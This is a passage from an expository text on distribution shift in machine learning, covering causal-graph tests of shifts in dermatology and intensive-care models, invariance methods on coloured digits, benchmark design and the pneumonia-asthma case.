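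Images have too many dimensions to compare this way, so Schrouff and colleagues train a model to predict the skin condition from the images and compare its outputs instead. This method can't detect changes in the images that don't affect the outputs.

To see how often the test finds arrows that don't exist, Schrouff and colleagues compared the source skin data with itself. The false positive rate should be 5%, and it ranged from 2% to 8.5% for the labels and from 2% to 7% for the images. To check the test's power, they discarded some of the younger acne patients, which made the average acne patient about ten years older. The test correctly found arrows to age and to the labels, with a strong effect for acne, and no arrow to the images.

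In another check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled each patient's labels at random among the 27 conditions. The test found differences in 19 of the labels and none in the images. They count this as a success because they hadn't altered the images, but the test seems to have missed an arrow into the image. In their graph the condition causes the image, and the shuffle changed P(image | label) a great deal, because a picture labelled "acne" could now show any of the conditions.

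### Skin photographs from the United States and Colombia

The dermatology model takes one to six photographs of a skin problem, plus the patient's age and sex, and ranks 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. The source data came from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. Schrouff and colleagues used 12,024 cases for training, 1,925 for tuning and 1,924 for testing, then tested the model on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table gives the share of cases in which the correct condition was among the model's top three.

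| Age of patients | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |
| All patients | 88.5% | 79.4% |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points, but accuracy for men and women still differed by less than one point in Colombia. The Colombian total includes 544 children, and the model did better on them than on any group of adults.

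In the graph, age and sex influence both the condition and the image, and the condition influences the image. The tests found an arrow from E to each part:

- **Age and sex.** The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data. The proportions of men and women were similar.
- **Condition.** After weighting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 conditions differed in frequency. Among women over 65, for instance, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, and actinic keratosis was more common in the Colombian data.
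- **Image.** After weighting for condition, age and sex, one dimension of the model's outputs differed. Some of the difference may come from how people take the photographs. For older women with seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, the median number of pictures was three in the US and five in Colombia, though the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

This is a compound shift, since E points at every variable in the graph. Schrouff and colleagues repeated the tests on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, and found differences in 25 conditions and 21 dimensions of the outputs. We would expect a larger shift there, because the clinics specialise in cancer and the median age of their patients was 58. But the number of significant results is a poor measure of the size of a shift, because tests can detect smaller differences in larger samples, and this sample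 was almost twelve times as large as the Colombian one.

### General and cardiac intensive care

The second model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days, using data from the first 24 hours. The source data covered 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The target data covered 10,442 patients in the same hospital's coronary care and cardiac surgery recovery units.

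Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units, at 79.7% against 78.6%, and the largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. Someone who checked only those two figures would have missed two other changes. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 rose from 78.8% to 83.2%, which moved them from one of the worse-served age groups to one of the better-served, and the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

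The tests again found three arrows from E. Patients in the cardiac units were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. After weighting for age and sex, 5 of 30 pre-existing illnesses differed in frequency between the units. Treatments also differed after weighting for those illnesses as well. Schrouff and colleagues found no significant difference in laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or in length of stay (p = 0.18), so they drew no arrows from E to these variables.

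They did not find the compound shift surprising. The reason a patient needs intensive care affects which unit they go to, as well as their treatment, test results and length of stay. That reason was neither a model input nor in the graph, so it acts as a hidden common cause.

The evidence that the two arrows are missing is weak. The classifier identified the kind of unit correctly 87.2% of the time from age, sex, illnesses and treatments, but only 58.6% of the time from age and sex alone. Evidently, few patients were comparable across the two kinds of unit, so the weighted comparison relied heavily on a small number of them. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the test for length of stay under-powered.

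### Guarantees lost in a compound shift

The arrows matter for fairness because the graph can sometimes guarantee that a model treats groups as it did before. Schrouff and colleagues list three such guarantees, each with a condition that one can check by d-separation:

- The error rate among patients with the same inputs stays the same if the label is independent of E given the inputs.
- The gap between groups in the average prediction stays the same if the inputs are independent of E given the group. A model with no such gap satisfies *demographic parity*.
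- The gap between groups among patients with the same true label stays the same if the inputs are independent of E given the group and the label. A model with no such gap satisfies *equalised odds*.

If E pointed only at age and sex in the dermatology graph, all three conditions would hold for a model that uses the image, age and sex. The arrow from E to the skin condition breaks the first, and the arrow from E to the image breaks the other two. The gaps could therefore widen in Colombia, though the graph doesn't imply that they will.

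Schrouff and colleagues show that a fairness correction made in the source environment can fail in a new one. They adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups. This reduced the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap increased to 11.4 points and the violation of equalised odds roughly tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16.

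Another approach is to use only inputs that meet the conditions, but in the intensive-care graph no inputs do. Training on more varied data didn't help much either. When Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian cases to the US training data, the skin model's overall accuracy in Colombia came closer to its accuracy on the source data. But the gap between age groups in how often the model's first choice was correct barely changed, from 11.5 points to 11.4.

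The remaining remedies are mostly changes to the project around the model. Developers can choose tasks where mistakes do less harm, or predict something less consequential than a diagnosis, such as the outline of a lesion. They can collect data from the intended sites early, which also makes the tests possible. They can then run the model at a new site without acting on its predictions, retrain it on local data if necessary, and keep monitoring it. Some algorithms adapt a model using a small set of labelled cases from the target, but without guarantees.

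A developer with no data from the new site can still test how well a model performs when one chosen mechanism changes. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give the example of how doctors decide which patients get a laboratory test. Their method keeps the patient population fixed and searches the existing data for the subset of a given size in which a change in test-ordering would worsen the model's performance most. Because the method can only select from existing data, it can't use emergency department records to test how a model would perform in intensive care.

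### How far to trust the arrows

The results depend on the graph that Schrouff and colleagues assumed, and in dermatology the arrow from label to image could reasonably be reversed. If clinicians label a case by looking at the photographs, the image causes the label. The analyst would then test P(image | age, sex) and P(label | image, age, sex) for changes. If eczema became less common but clinicians labelled any given picture as before, this second graph would have an arrow from E to the image and none to the label. The same change is a label shift in the original graph. Schrouff and colleagues treat the clinicians' label as a good approximation of the true condition, and they call the value of their graphs "purely illustrative".

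The graph also omits variables that may explain some of the arrows. The US data included medical history and symptoms, but the other datasets didn't, so Schrouff and colleagues left both out. Skin type was available for the Colombian patients and differed from the US distribution, but it isn't in the graph either. The arrow from E to the image could therefore partly reflect differences in the patients rather than in the photography.

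Reducing images to model outputs also makes it harder to tell different shifts apart. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence. Weighting by condition should separate the two, but only if the weights balance the conditions. Schrouff and colleagues capped the weights at 10 because extreme weights made the results too variable. Any imbalance left by the cap could produce a false arrow to the image.

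They advise using the test to flag possible problems, not to certify that a mechanism is stable. A missing arrow should therefore not be taken as proof of stability, especially in the intensive-care data.

Even a correct set of arrows wouldn't explain why accuracy fell so much for older Colombians. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that the best possible predictor may perform differently across groups, for instance because one group has more hard cases. Perhaps older patients in Colombia had conditions that are harder to recognise. That can't be the whole explanation, since the relation between age and accuracy also changed within single conditions, though the numbers of patients were small. Explaining the fall more fully requires estimating how much each arrow contributes to it.

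### Dividing a change among mechanisms

The usual way to do this is to start with the source distribution, replace one mechanism at a time with its counterpart from the target, and record how much the quantity of interest changes at each step. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the method for the mean of a variable. Each mechanism's contribution depends on the order of the replacements, so the method averages that contribution over all possible orders to get the mechanism's *Shapley value*.

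In the outbreak example, prevalence rises from 10% to 50%. If pollen also raises the symptom rate among the healthy from 10% to 30%, while the rate among the sick stays at 90%, the share of people with the symptom rises 42 points, from 18% to 60%. If we change prevalence first, prevalence adds 32 points and pollen adds 10. If we change the symptom rate among the healthy first, prevalence adds 24 points and pollen adds 18. Averaged over the two orders, prevalence adds 28 points and pollen adds 14.

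This method also requires the right graph. If the analyst had drawn the arrow from symptom to disease, the method would have attributed all 42 points to a change in P(symptom), which explains nothing.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data came from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. In the paper's graph, the image causes the label, because the label is an outline that an annotator draws on the scan. The paper measured performance by how well the model's outline overlaps with the annotator's.

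When Gordaliza and colleagues tested a model against a different annotator, changes in annotation contributed an average of 7.4 points to the change in performance and changes in imaging 1.6. When they tested it at a different centre, imaging contributed 6.5 points and annotation 2.6. These figures are more useful than a list of arrows because a hospital can use them to decide whether to work on its scanners or its annotation guidelines first. But the contributions varied so much between comparisons that the standard deviations exceeded the averages (7.4 ± 8.9, for example). The true contributions were also unknown, and Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on synthetic data where they are known.

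Several recent methods don't need a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether a model's performance has dropped a lot in any subgroup, then looks for a small set of variables whose shift would account for the drop. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) looks for a few inputs that account for a change in P(Y | X), using a method that needs few samples from the target. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the data, such as a change in the proportion of employed loan applicants who earn less than $50,000.

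In one example from Bewley and colleagues, a model's predicted rate of malignant breast tumours fell by 25 points between an early batch of cases and later ones. They trace most of the fall to a larger share of cases with low values of one measurement of the cells. From this, a hospital would know to look at that measurement, but not whether the patients, the referrals or the laboratory's procedure had changed.

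It is also hard to tell from only two environments whether several arrows have one source. In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) use many environments and look for variables whose mechanisms appear to change together. If a hidden cause changes, the observed mechanisms of its direct effects change. If the way cases are selected for the data changes, the observed mechanisms of all variables upstream of the selection change.

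One test of the method used measurements of proteins and other molecules in immune cells, with a protein called PKC removed from the data. The method correctly detected a hidden common cause and identified three of the four molecules that PKC directly affects. It assumes that true mechanism changes are rare and independent of one another. In principle, it could have detected something like the missing reason for admission in the intensive-care data, but it would have needed data from many more than two kinds of unit.

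### A change in the population or a fault in the records

All of these methods can mistake a change in how a system records people for a change in the people themselves. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose adding the recording process to the graph. Their example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave. If recorded customer activity falls, customers may be less active, or the software that reads the activity logs may have failed.

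A causal system map has separate layers for the outside world, the main parts of the company's system and the components within each part. It also has nodes for settings and faults, such as a model's version or how up to date a table is. The analyst divides the shift among the mechanisms in one layer at a time, to find first which part of the system is responsible and then which component. If the shift traces back to where data enter the system, the analyst checks whether a known outside cause, such as a service outage, explains it. If none does, the result is "cannot determine", because the cause could still be an undetected fault or something in the world that the map omits. Reporting this is more honest than forcing the blame onto some node, but the 2025 paper only proposes the method and has no experiments.

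The follow-up, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), measures how far off performance estimates are when a shift is attributed to the wrong mechanism. A model predicted which customers would leave a music-streaming service, and the task was to estimate how well it was doing before anyone knew who would leave. In one scenario, more users had low activity. In another, a fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

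| What had changed | Estimate assumes no change | Estimate assumes the users changed | Estimate assumes the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records faulty | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right, and otherwise did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Reweighting for a change in users fails when the fault occurs because many users with zero recorded activity are in fact active and unlikely to leave.

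Leest and colleagues propose logging the faults. If the system records which users' data it failed to retrieve, an analyst can reproduce the same failures in older data whose outcomes are known. The analyst then reweights those data to match the current users, using variables that the fault didn't affect. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, modelling both changes generally gave better estimates than modelling only one. The method also estimates how much performance the company would regain by repairing a given fault, which the arrows alone can't show.

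This method handles only faults that someone has logged, and only changes in users that show up in the unaffected variables. For example, if all the activity records are a week out of date, reweighting by age and country can correct for a different mix of users, but not for a fall in activity among users of the same age and country.

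## Coloured and rotated digits: why no single invariance rule fits every graph

The methods described so far need some data from the setting where the model will be deployed, or at least an idea of which mechanisms may change there. A developer who has neither can look for a relation to the label that is the same across several training environments and hope that it also holds in the next one. Which relation to look for depends on the graph. An artificial test with coloured digits shows this clearly because its designers know every arrow in the graph.

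### Digits whose colour stops matching the label

Coloured MNIST starts from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the designers flip a quarter of the labels at random. They then colour each digit red or green according to its label, with some exceptions. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) uses a version in which colour matches the label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

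The graph is shape → label → colour ← E, with arrows from both shape and colour to the image. P(label | shape) is stable because the only arrow from E goes to colour. P(label | colour) can change with E because colour is a collider between E and the label.

A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, while one that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled data, so it favours colour. When shape and colour conflict in the training data, the odds are 17 to 9 that colour is right, so the most accurate rule for that data ignores shape.

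Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does only because the designers flipped some of the labels. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would add nothing. Colour becomes the better predictor once the designers flip more than 15% of the labels. Experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) are consistent with this. With little label noise, models that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate after the relation between colour and label weakened. With more noise, models that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate after that change.

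### Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation

Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016, for data with a list of measured inputs. It tests every set S of inputs for the condition

Y ⟂ E | X_S,

where ⟂ means "is independent of". In other words, P_e(Y | X_S) must be the same in every environment e. The method keeps all the sets that pass and returns only the inputs that belong to every one of them. If E has no arrow to Y and there are no hidden common causes, the set of Y's parents passes. Every input that the method returns is then a parent of Y, apart from errors in the tests.

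Suppose we had shape and colour as two separate variables. Colour alone fails the invariance test, because it matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Shape and colour together also fail. If the shape indicates label 1 and the colour indicates 0, the chance that the label is 1 is 25% in the first environment and 43% in the second. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty set, since about half of the labels are 1 in both environments. The method returns only the inputs that belong to every passing set, so here it returns nothing. To identify shape as a cause, we would need an environment with a different mix of digits, so that P(Y) changed too.

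With images there is a further difficulty, which is that no subset of the pixels is "the shape". Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore learns a function φ that turns an image into features. It requires a single classifier w to be the best one in every environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

subject to R_e(w ∘ φ) ≤ R_e(w′ ∘ φ) for every classifier w′ and every e.

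R_e is the average loss in environment e. With the usual losses, the best classifier for given features predicts P_e(Y | φ(X)), so the requirement amounts to Y ⟂ E | φ(X). Invariant causal prediction imposes the same condition, but on chosen inputs instead of learned features. The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so developers add a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows when a small adjustment to the classifier would reduce the loss in an environment.

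Other methods rely on different independences. Kaur and colleagues sort the popular methods into three groups. We can use d-separation and a little arithmetic to check whether shape and colour meet each group's condition in Coloured MNIST.

| Condition on the features φ | Methods | Does shape meet it? | Does colour meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ ⟂ E | MMD, DANN, CORAL | yes | yes |
| Y ⟂ E given φ | IRM, VREx | yes | no |
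| φ ⟂ E given Y | C-MMD, CDANN | yes | no |

Colour meets the condition in the top row because about half of the digits are red in every environment, so a method that enforces only this condition can still rely on colour. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that match the distribution of inputs across environments, which often align backgrounds, gender or colour instead of the features that matter. In its experiments, some existing methods did worse than ERM.

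### Four relations between an attribute and the label

Kaur and colleagues generalise the digit graph to any number of attributes. An attribute A is a property such as colour or rotation that affects the image X but doesn't cause the label. The causal features X_c, which nobody measures directly, do cause the label. The graph therefore has the arrows X_c → Y and X_c → X ← A, and E points at the attributes. An attribute can relate to the label in four ways:

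- **Independent.** The attribute has nothing to do with the label. In the rotated version of the digits, the angle differs between environments but not between labels.
- **Causal.** The label influences the attribute, as it does with colour.
- **Confounded.** A hidden common cause C influences both the label and the attribute.
- **Selected.** Whether a case enters the data depends on both its label and its attribute.

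Each relation implies different independences between X_c and the attribute. The table assumes that X_c has the same distribution in every environment.

| Relation | X_c ⟂ A | X_c ⟂ A given Y |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | holds | holds |
| Causal | fails | holds |
| Confounded | holds | fails |
| Selected | fails | holds |

The causal row follows from the two paths between X_c and A. The collider X blocks the path X_c → X ← A as long as we don't condition on the image. The chain X_c → Y → A is open, so X_c and A are dependent, but conditioning on Y blocks this chain and makes them independent. In the digit example, digits that look like a 7 are mostly one colour, but among digits with the same label, shape and colour are unrelated.

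In the confounded row, the second path is X_c → Y ← C → A. Y is now a collider, so X_c and A are independent until we condition on Y. Suppose X_c and C are independent and each is present in half of all cases. The label is 1 if at least one of them is present, and A is a copy of C. Across all cases, A is present in half of those with X_c and half of those without it. But among cases with label 1, A is present in half of those with X_c and all of those without it. A method that forces its features to be independent of A given the label would therefore have to discard information about X_c, which it needs to predict the label.

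No column of the table holds in every row. Conditioning on E as well doesn't help, and X_c ⟂ E fails under selection. Kaur and colleagues also prove that a model's output must satisfy every independence that X_c satisfies. If it violates one, it must depend on the attribute. One can then construct two environments with the same P(Y), P(A) and P(X_c) but a different P(A | Y), and the model's loss will differ between them. They conclude that any method with one fixed condition fails on some graph.

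They apply this conclusion to IRM too, but their list of independences doesn't include IRM's condition, which relates the label to the environment. They assume that P(Y | X_c) never changes, so X_c meets IRM's condition under all four relations if E is a separate node that points only at the attributes. Other features can meet it too. Suppose the training digits are rotated by 15° in one environment and 60° in the other, and the learned features retain the angle. No feature value then occurs in both environments, so there is nothing to compare and the condition holds trivially, but the model may still fail on digits rotated by 90°.

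The result also depends on the arrow pointing from X_c to Y. If the label causes the features instead, as a disease causes symptoms, Y can't be a collider on a path from X_c to the attribute. Kaur and colleagues show in an appendix that X_c ⟂ A given Y then holds for all four relations, so one rule would be enough for such a diagnostic model. The choice of rule becomes a problem only when the features cause the label or the direction is unknown.

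We can sometimes tell from data which relation holds. If all the attributes associated with the label are recorded and of the same type, and X_c doesn't vary with the environment, then Y ⟂ E given A indicates selection. If that fails but X ⟂ E given A and Y, the relation is causal, and otherwise it is confounded. When X_c does vary with the environment, data can't distinguish the three relations, and the user has to say which applies. Kaur and colleagues consider this easier than drawing a full graph, but the choice can be arguable even in their own examples. In one medical dataset, patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and they classify position as confounded. If illness made the patients lie down, the relation is causal and the other condition applies.

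### Tests on digits, toys and birds

Kaur and colleagues turned this analysis into a method called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user states how each attribute relates to the label, and the method derives the independences that X_c must satisfy. It then adds a term to the ordinary loss that penalizes violations. For colour, this term measures how much the model's outputs differ between red and green digits with the same label from the same environment.

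They compared CACM with ERM and 14 other methods on three datasets, with one shifting attribute and with two. The second dataset, after the digits, has photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting was correlated with category in training but not in the test, and the camera angle varied independently. The third, Waterbirds, has land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched the kind of bird 95% of the time in training. For the two-shift version of Waterbirds, they darkened half of the training pictures and added rain to all the test pictures. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, measured for Waterbirds on the worst combination of bird and background.

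| What shifts | ERM | Best of the 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: camera angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

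Six different methods produced the eight scores in the third column, so none of them was reliably good. Under the colour shift alone, the best existing method was IRM, with an accuracy of 50.0%. Its score hardly varied between runs, so it had probably learned to ignore the image. When colour and rotation shifted together, the best accuracy among the existing methods was 49.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the rotation shift lowered CACM's accuracy more, from 70.4% to 54.1%, but it was still the highest.

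The comparison does not show that CACM won because it used the right condition, since CACM also had more information. On the digits and toys, it received the colour or lighting of each training image, while the other methods received only the environment. According to the table of conditions above, C-MMD's condition also rules out colour, yet C-MMD scored 29.4%. It has to detect colour from a difference of 10 percentage points between two environments, whereas CACM can compare red and green digits directly.

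On Waterbirds with a single shift, all the methods had the same information, because the background defined the environments. C-MMD enforced the same independence as CACM but scored 77.0% against CACM's 84.5%, so the choice of condition can't explain the gap. DANN scored higher than C-MMD, at 78.5%, even though its condition is wrong for this graph. Kaur and colleagues also defined the environments by the attribute in a synthetic task, where the best existing method reached 75.0% against CACM's 89.3%. So how a method enforces its condition evidently matters too.

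The experiment on the toys gives cleaner evidence because Kaur and colleagues changed only the condition. Accuracy was 72.7% when they made the features independent of lighting, and 76.2% when they did so within each environment. Both conditions are wrong when the label influences the lighting. Conditioning on the label gave 79.7%, and conditioning on both label and environment gave 85.4%. Adding the environment helped because the environments contained different toys, so X_c varied with E. The digits have the same distribution in every environment, and adding it for them raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. When they increased the weight of the penalty, accuracy fell below 40% with a wrong condition and stayed about the same with the right one.

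These accuracies are all somewhat optimistic because Kaur and colleagues chose each method's settings using data from the test distribution, which a developer facing an unknown environment wouldn't have. They also used small models, with a two-layer network for the digits and standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the toys and birds.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to remove the need for the user to name the relation. Their method measures how badly the current features violate each of the three conditions in the table of methods above, then shifts the penalty towards the one they violate least. They reason that features can meet the right condition and still predict well, but must lose useful information to meet a wrong one. This doesn't quite apply to Coloured MNIST, where shape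 meets all three conditions.

In Behnam and Wang's version of the coloured-digit test, ERM scored 27.2%, IRM 21.3% and the new method 45.2%, which is still worse than guessing. Another method always enforced the condition they regard as correct for this graph, φ ⟂ E given Y, and it scored 10.3%, about what a model gets by following colour alone. Enforcing the right condition evidently helps little if the penalty is too weak to overcome the shortcut. They also tested pictures of the same objects as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Whichever style they held out, the data violated all three conditions, so the method could only use the one that came closest to holding.

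### Do the benchmarks contain these shifts?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets with several environments each, and compared nine algorithms on it. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all seven datasets, so methods built on invariance showed no advantage. If the choice of rule matters as much as the digit examples suggest, we would expect these methods to beat ERM on standard benchmarks whenever their rule is right.

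One explanation is that invariance is unnecessary in practice; another is that the benchmarks lack the shift these methods are meant to handle. *Spawrious* (2023) pointed out that, apart from the coloured digits, the DomainBed datasets aren't built with a correlation between environment and label that changes at test time. It also called the coloured digits too simple to represent real backgrounds.

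Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) made the argument precise in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate in the test environment, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a benchmark penalised models for using an unstable cue, this pattern should disappear, because using the cue would raise training accuracy and lower test accuracy. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on such cues, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern.

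For a benchmark to be a good test, an attribute's mechanism must change enough to make relying on that attribute harmful. An arrow from E to the attribute shows only that the mechanism changes. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in training and 80% in the test, a model that used colour would still beat one that relied on shape. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a harmful cue. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for the tube will miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet.

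An average can hide such failures even in a dataset that contains them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the test images for a subset on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments had lower accuracy. They used some of the models to choose the subset and others to check it. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between training and test accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. For animals photographed by automatic cameras, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images (16%), which had more partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

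Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation that the search was designed to find. In the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the search found only a small subset with a negative correlation, about 6% to 8% of the test images. Such a subset shows that the better models have a specific weakness, but not that the images from any real hospital or forest would consist mostly of such cases.

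### Large pretrained models

Nobody appears to have repeated Kaur and colleagues' comparison of conditions on large pretrained models, so the evidence about those models is indirect. More data can reduce the problem. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version of the coloured digits on which all the methods did much better than in Kaur and colleagues' test. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69% in the test environment, IRM 72%, and a model given the digits in grey 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores rose to 90%, 91% and 93%.

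Pretraining may have a similar effect. Behnam and Wang's method beat ERM by 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets when they kept the pretrained image network fixed. When they retrained the whole network and tested on photographs, ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and their own method 95.0%. They suggest the scores were similar because the network had already learned from similar photographs in ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects to the benchmarks for the same reason, since pretrained weights can carry information about a supposedly unseen environment. It is hard to find an ordinary photograph from an environment that is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

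Pretrained models still use unstable cues. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) found at least one such cue, like the snow behind a polar bear, in 43% to 74% of the images in each of 11 common datasets. It studied vision-language models that recognise objects using a pool of descriptive attributes. Removing the unstable cues from that pool improved accuracy on images that lacked those cues.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports an attempt to stop two such models, with 11 and 7 billion parameters, from relying on misleading cues. The researchers mixed a growing share of examples with misleading cues into the training data, and tested the models on kinds of cue absent from that data. Accuracy on these rose with the share of misleading examples, so the models had learned something more general than a list of cues to avoid. But their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, perhaps because they had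 learned a new shortcut that works only when a picture is misleading.

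## Asthma in hospital data: changed policies, selected patients and the size of a shift

The designers of the coloured-digit tests decide what changes, but many changes in hospital records come from decisions about patients, such as who goes to intensive care and who gets a blood test. A model can learn the effects of these decisions as if they were facts about disease, and its predictions then go wrong when the decisions change.

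### A history of asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule described the data correctly, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

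In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the doctors called that explanation probable, and that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier. The patient records can't confirm either explanation, because none of their 46 features shows who went to intensive care.

The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had presumably learned the asthma pattern too and nobody could see what else it had learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients, 11% of whom had died. It again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

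### Which predictions are stable

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) includes a causal graph for this case. All the patients have pneumonia, so we can leave out the pneumonia node. Asthma has arrows to intensive care and death, and intensive care has an arrow to death. The admission policy may differ between hospitals, so E has an arrow to intensive care.

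If the records show who went to intensive care, we can estimate P(death | asthma, intensive care), which is stable across environments because conditioning on both variables blocks both paths from E to death. Conditioning on intensive care blocks the chain E → intensive care → death. It also opens the path E → intensive care ← asthma → death, where intensive care is a collider, but conditioning on asthma blocks that path.

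If the records don't include it, the chain stays open and P(death | asthma) is unstable. The invented numbers below illustrate how bad the result can be.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in intensive care | 5% | 5% |
| Risk of death on an ordinary ward | 25% | 10% |
| Overall risk if 90% of asthmatics and 10% of others go to intensive care | 7% | 9.5% |
| Overall risk if 10% of both groups go to intensive care | 23% | 9.5% |

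The top two rows hold under any policy. A model without access to them learns the third row, in which asthma looks protective, and keeps predicting a 7% risk after the policy has changed and the true risk is 23%. Deleting the unrecorded variable from the graph leaves E → death ← asthma, the graph of concept shift. So whether the policy change counts as concept shift or as a change in an input depends on whether the hospital records that variable.

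Removing asthma from the model's inputs doesn't help, because the path from E through intensive care to death is still open. If a tenth of the patients have asthma, the overall death rate rises from 9.25% to 10.85%. All the extra deaths are among asthmatics, whom the model can no longer identify. Caruana also warns that deleting such variables doesn't solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing, would probably carry part of the same pattern.

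Recording intensive care is enough only if the graph is complete. Doctors also send patients who look very ill to intensive care, which makes intensive care a collider between E and severity. If the records don't include severity, P(death | asthma, intensive care) becomes unstable as well.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the core problem in the pneumonia case was the choice of what to estimate, not a shift. The model estimated the chance of survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know patients' chance of survival if sent home. The original researchers had stated that they assumed the two chances would be similar for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for patients with asthma.

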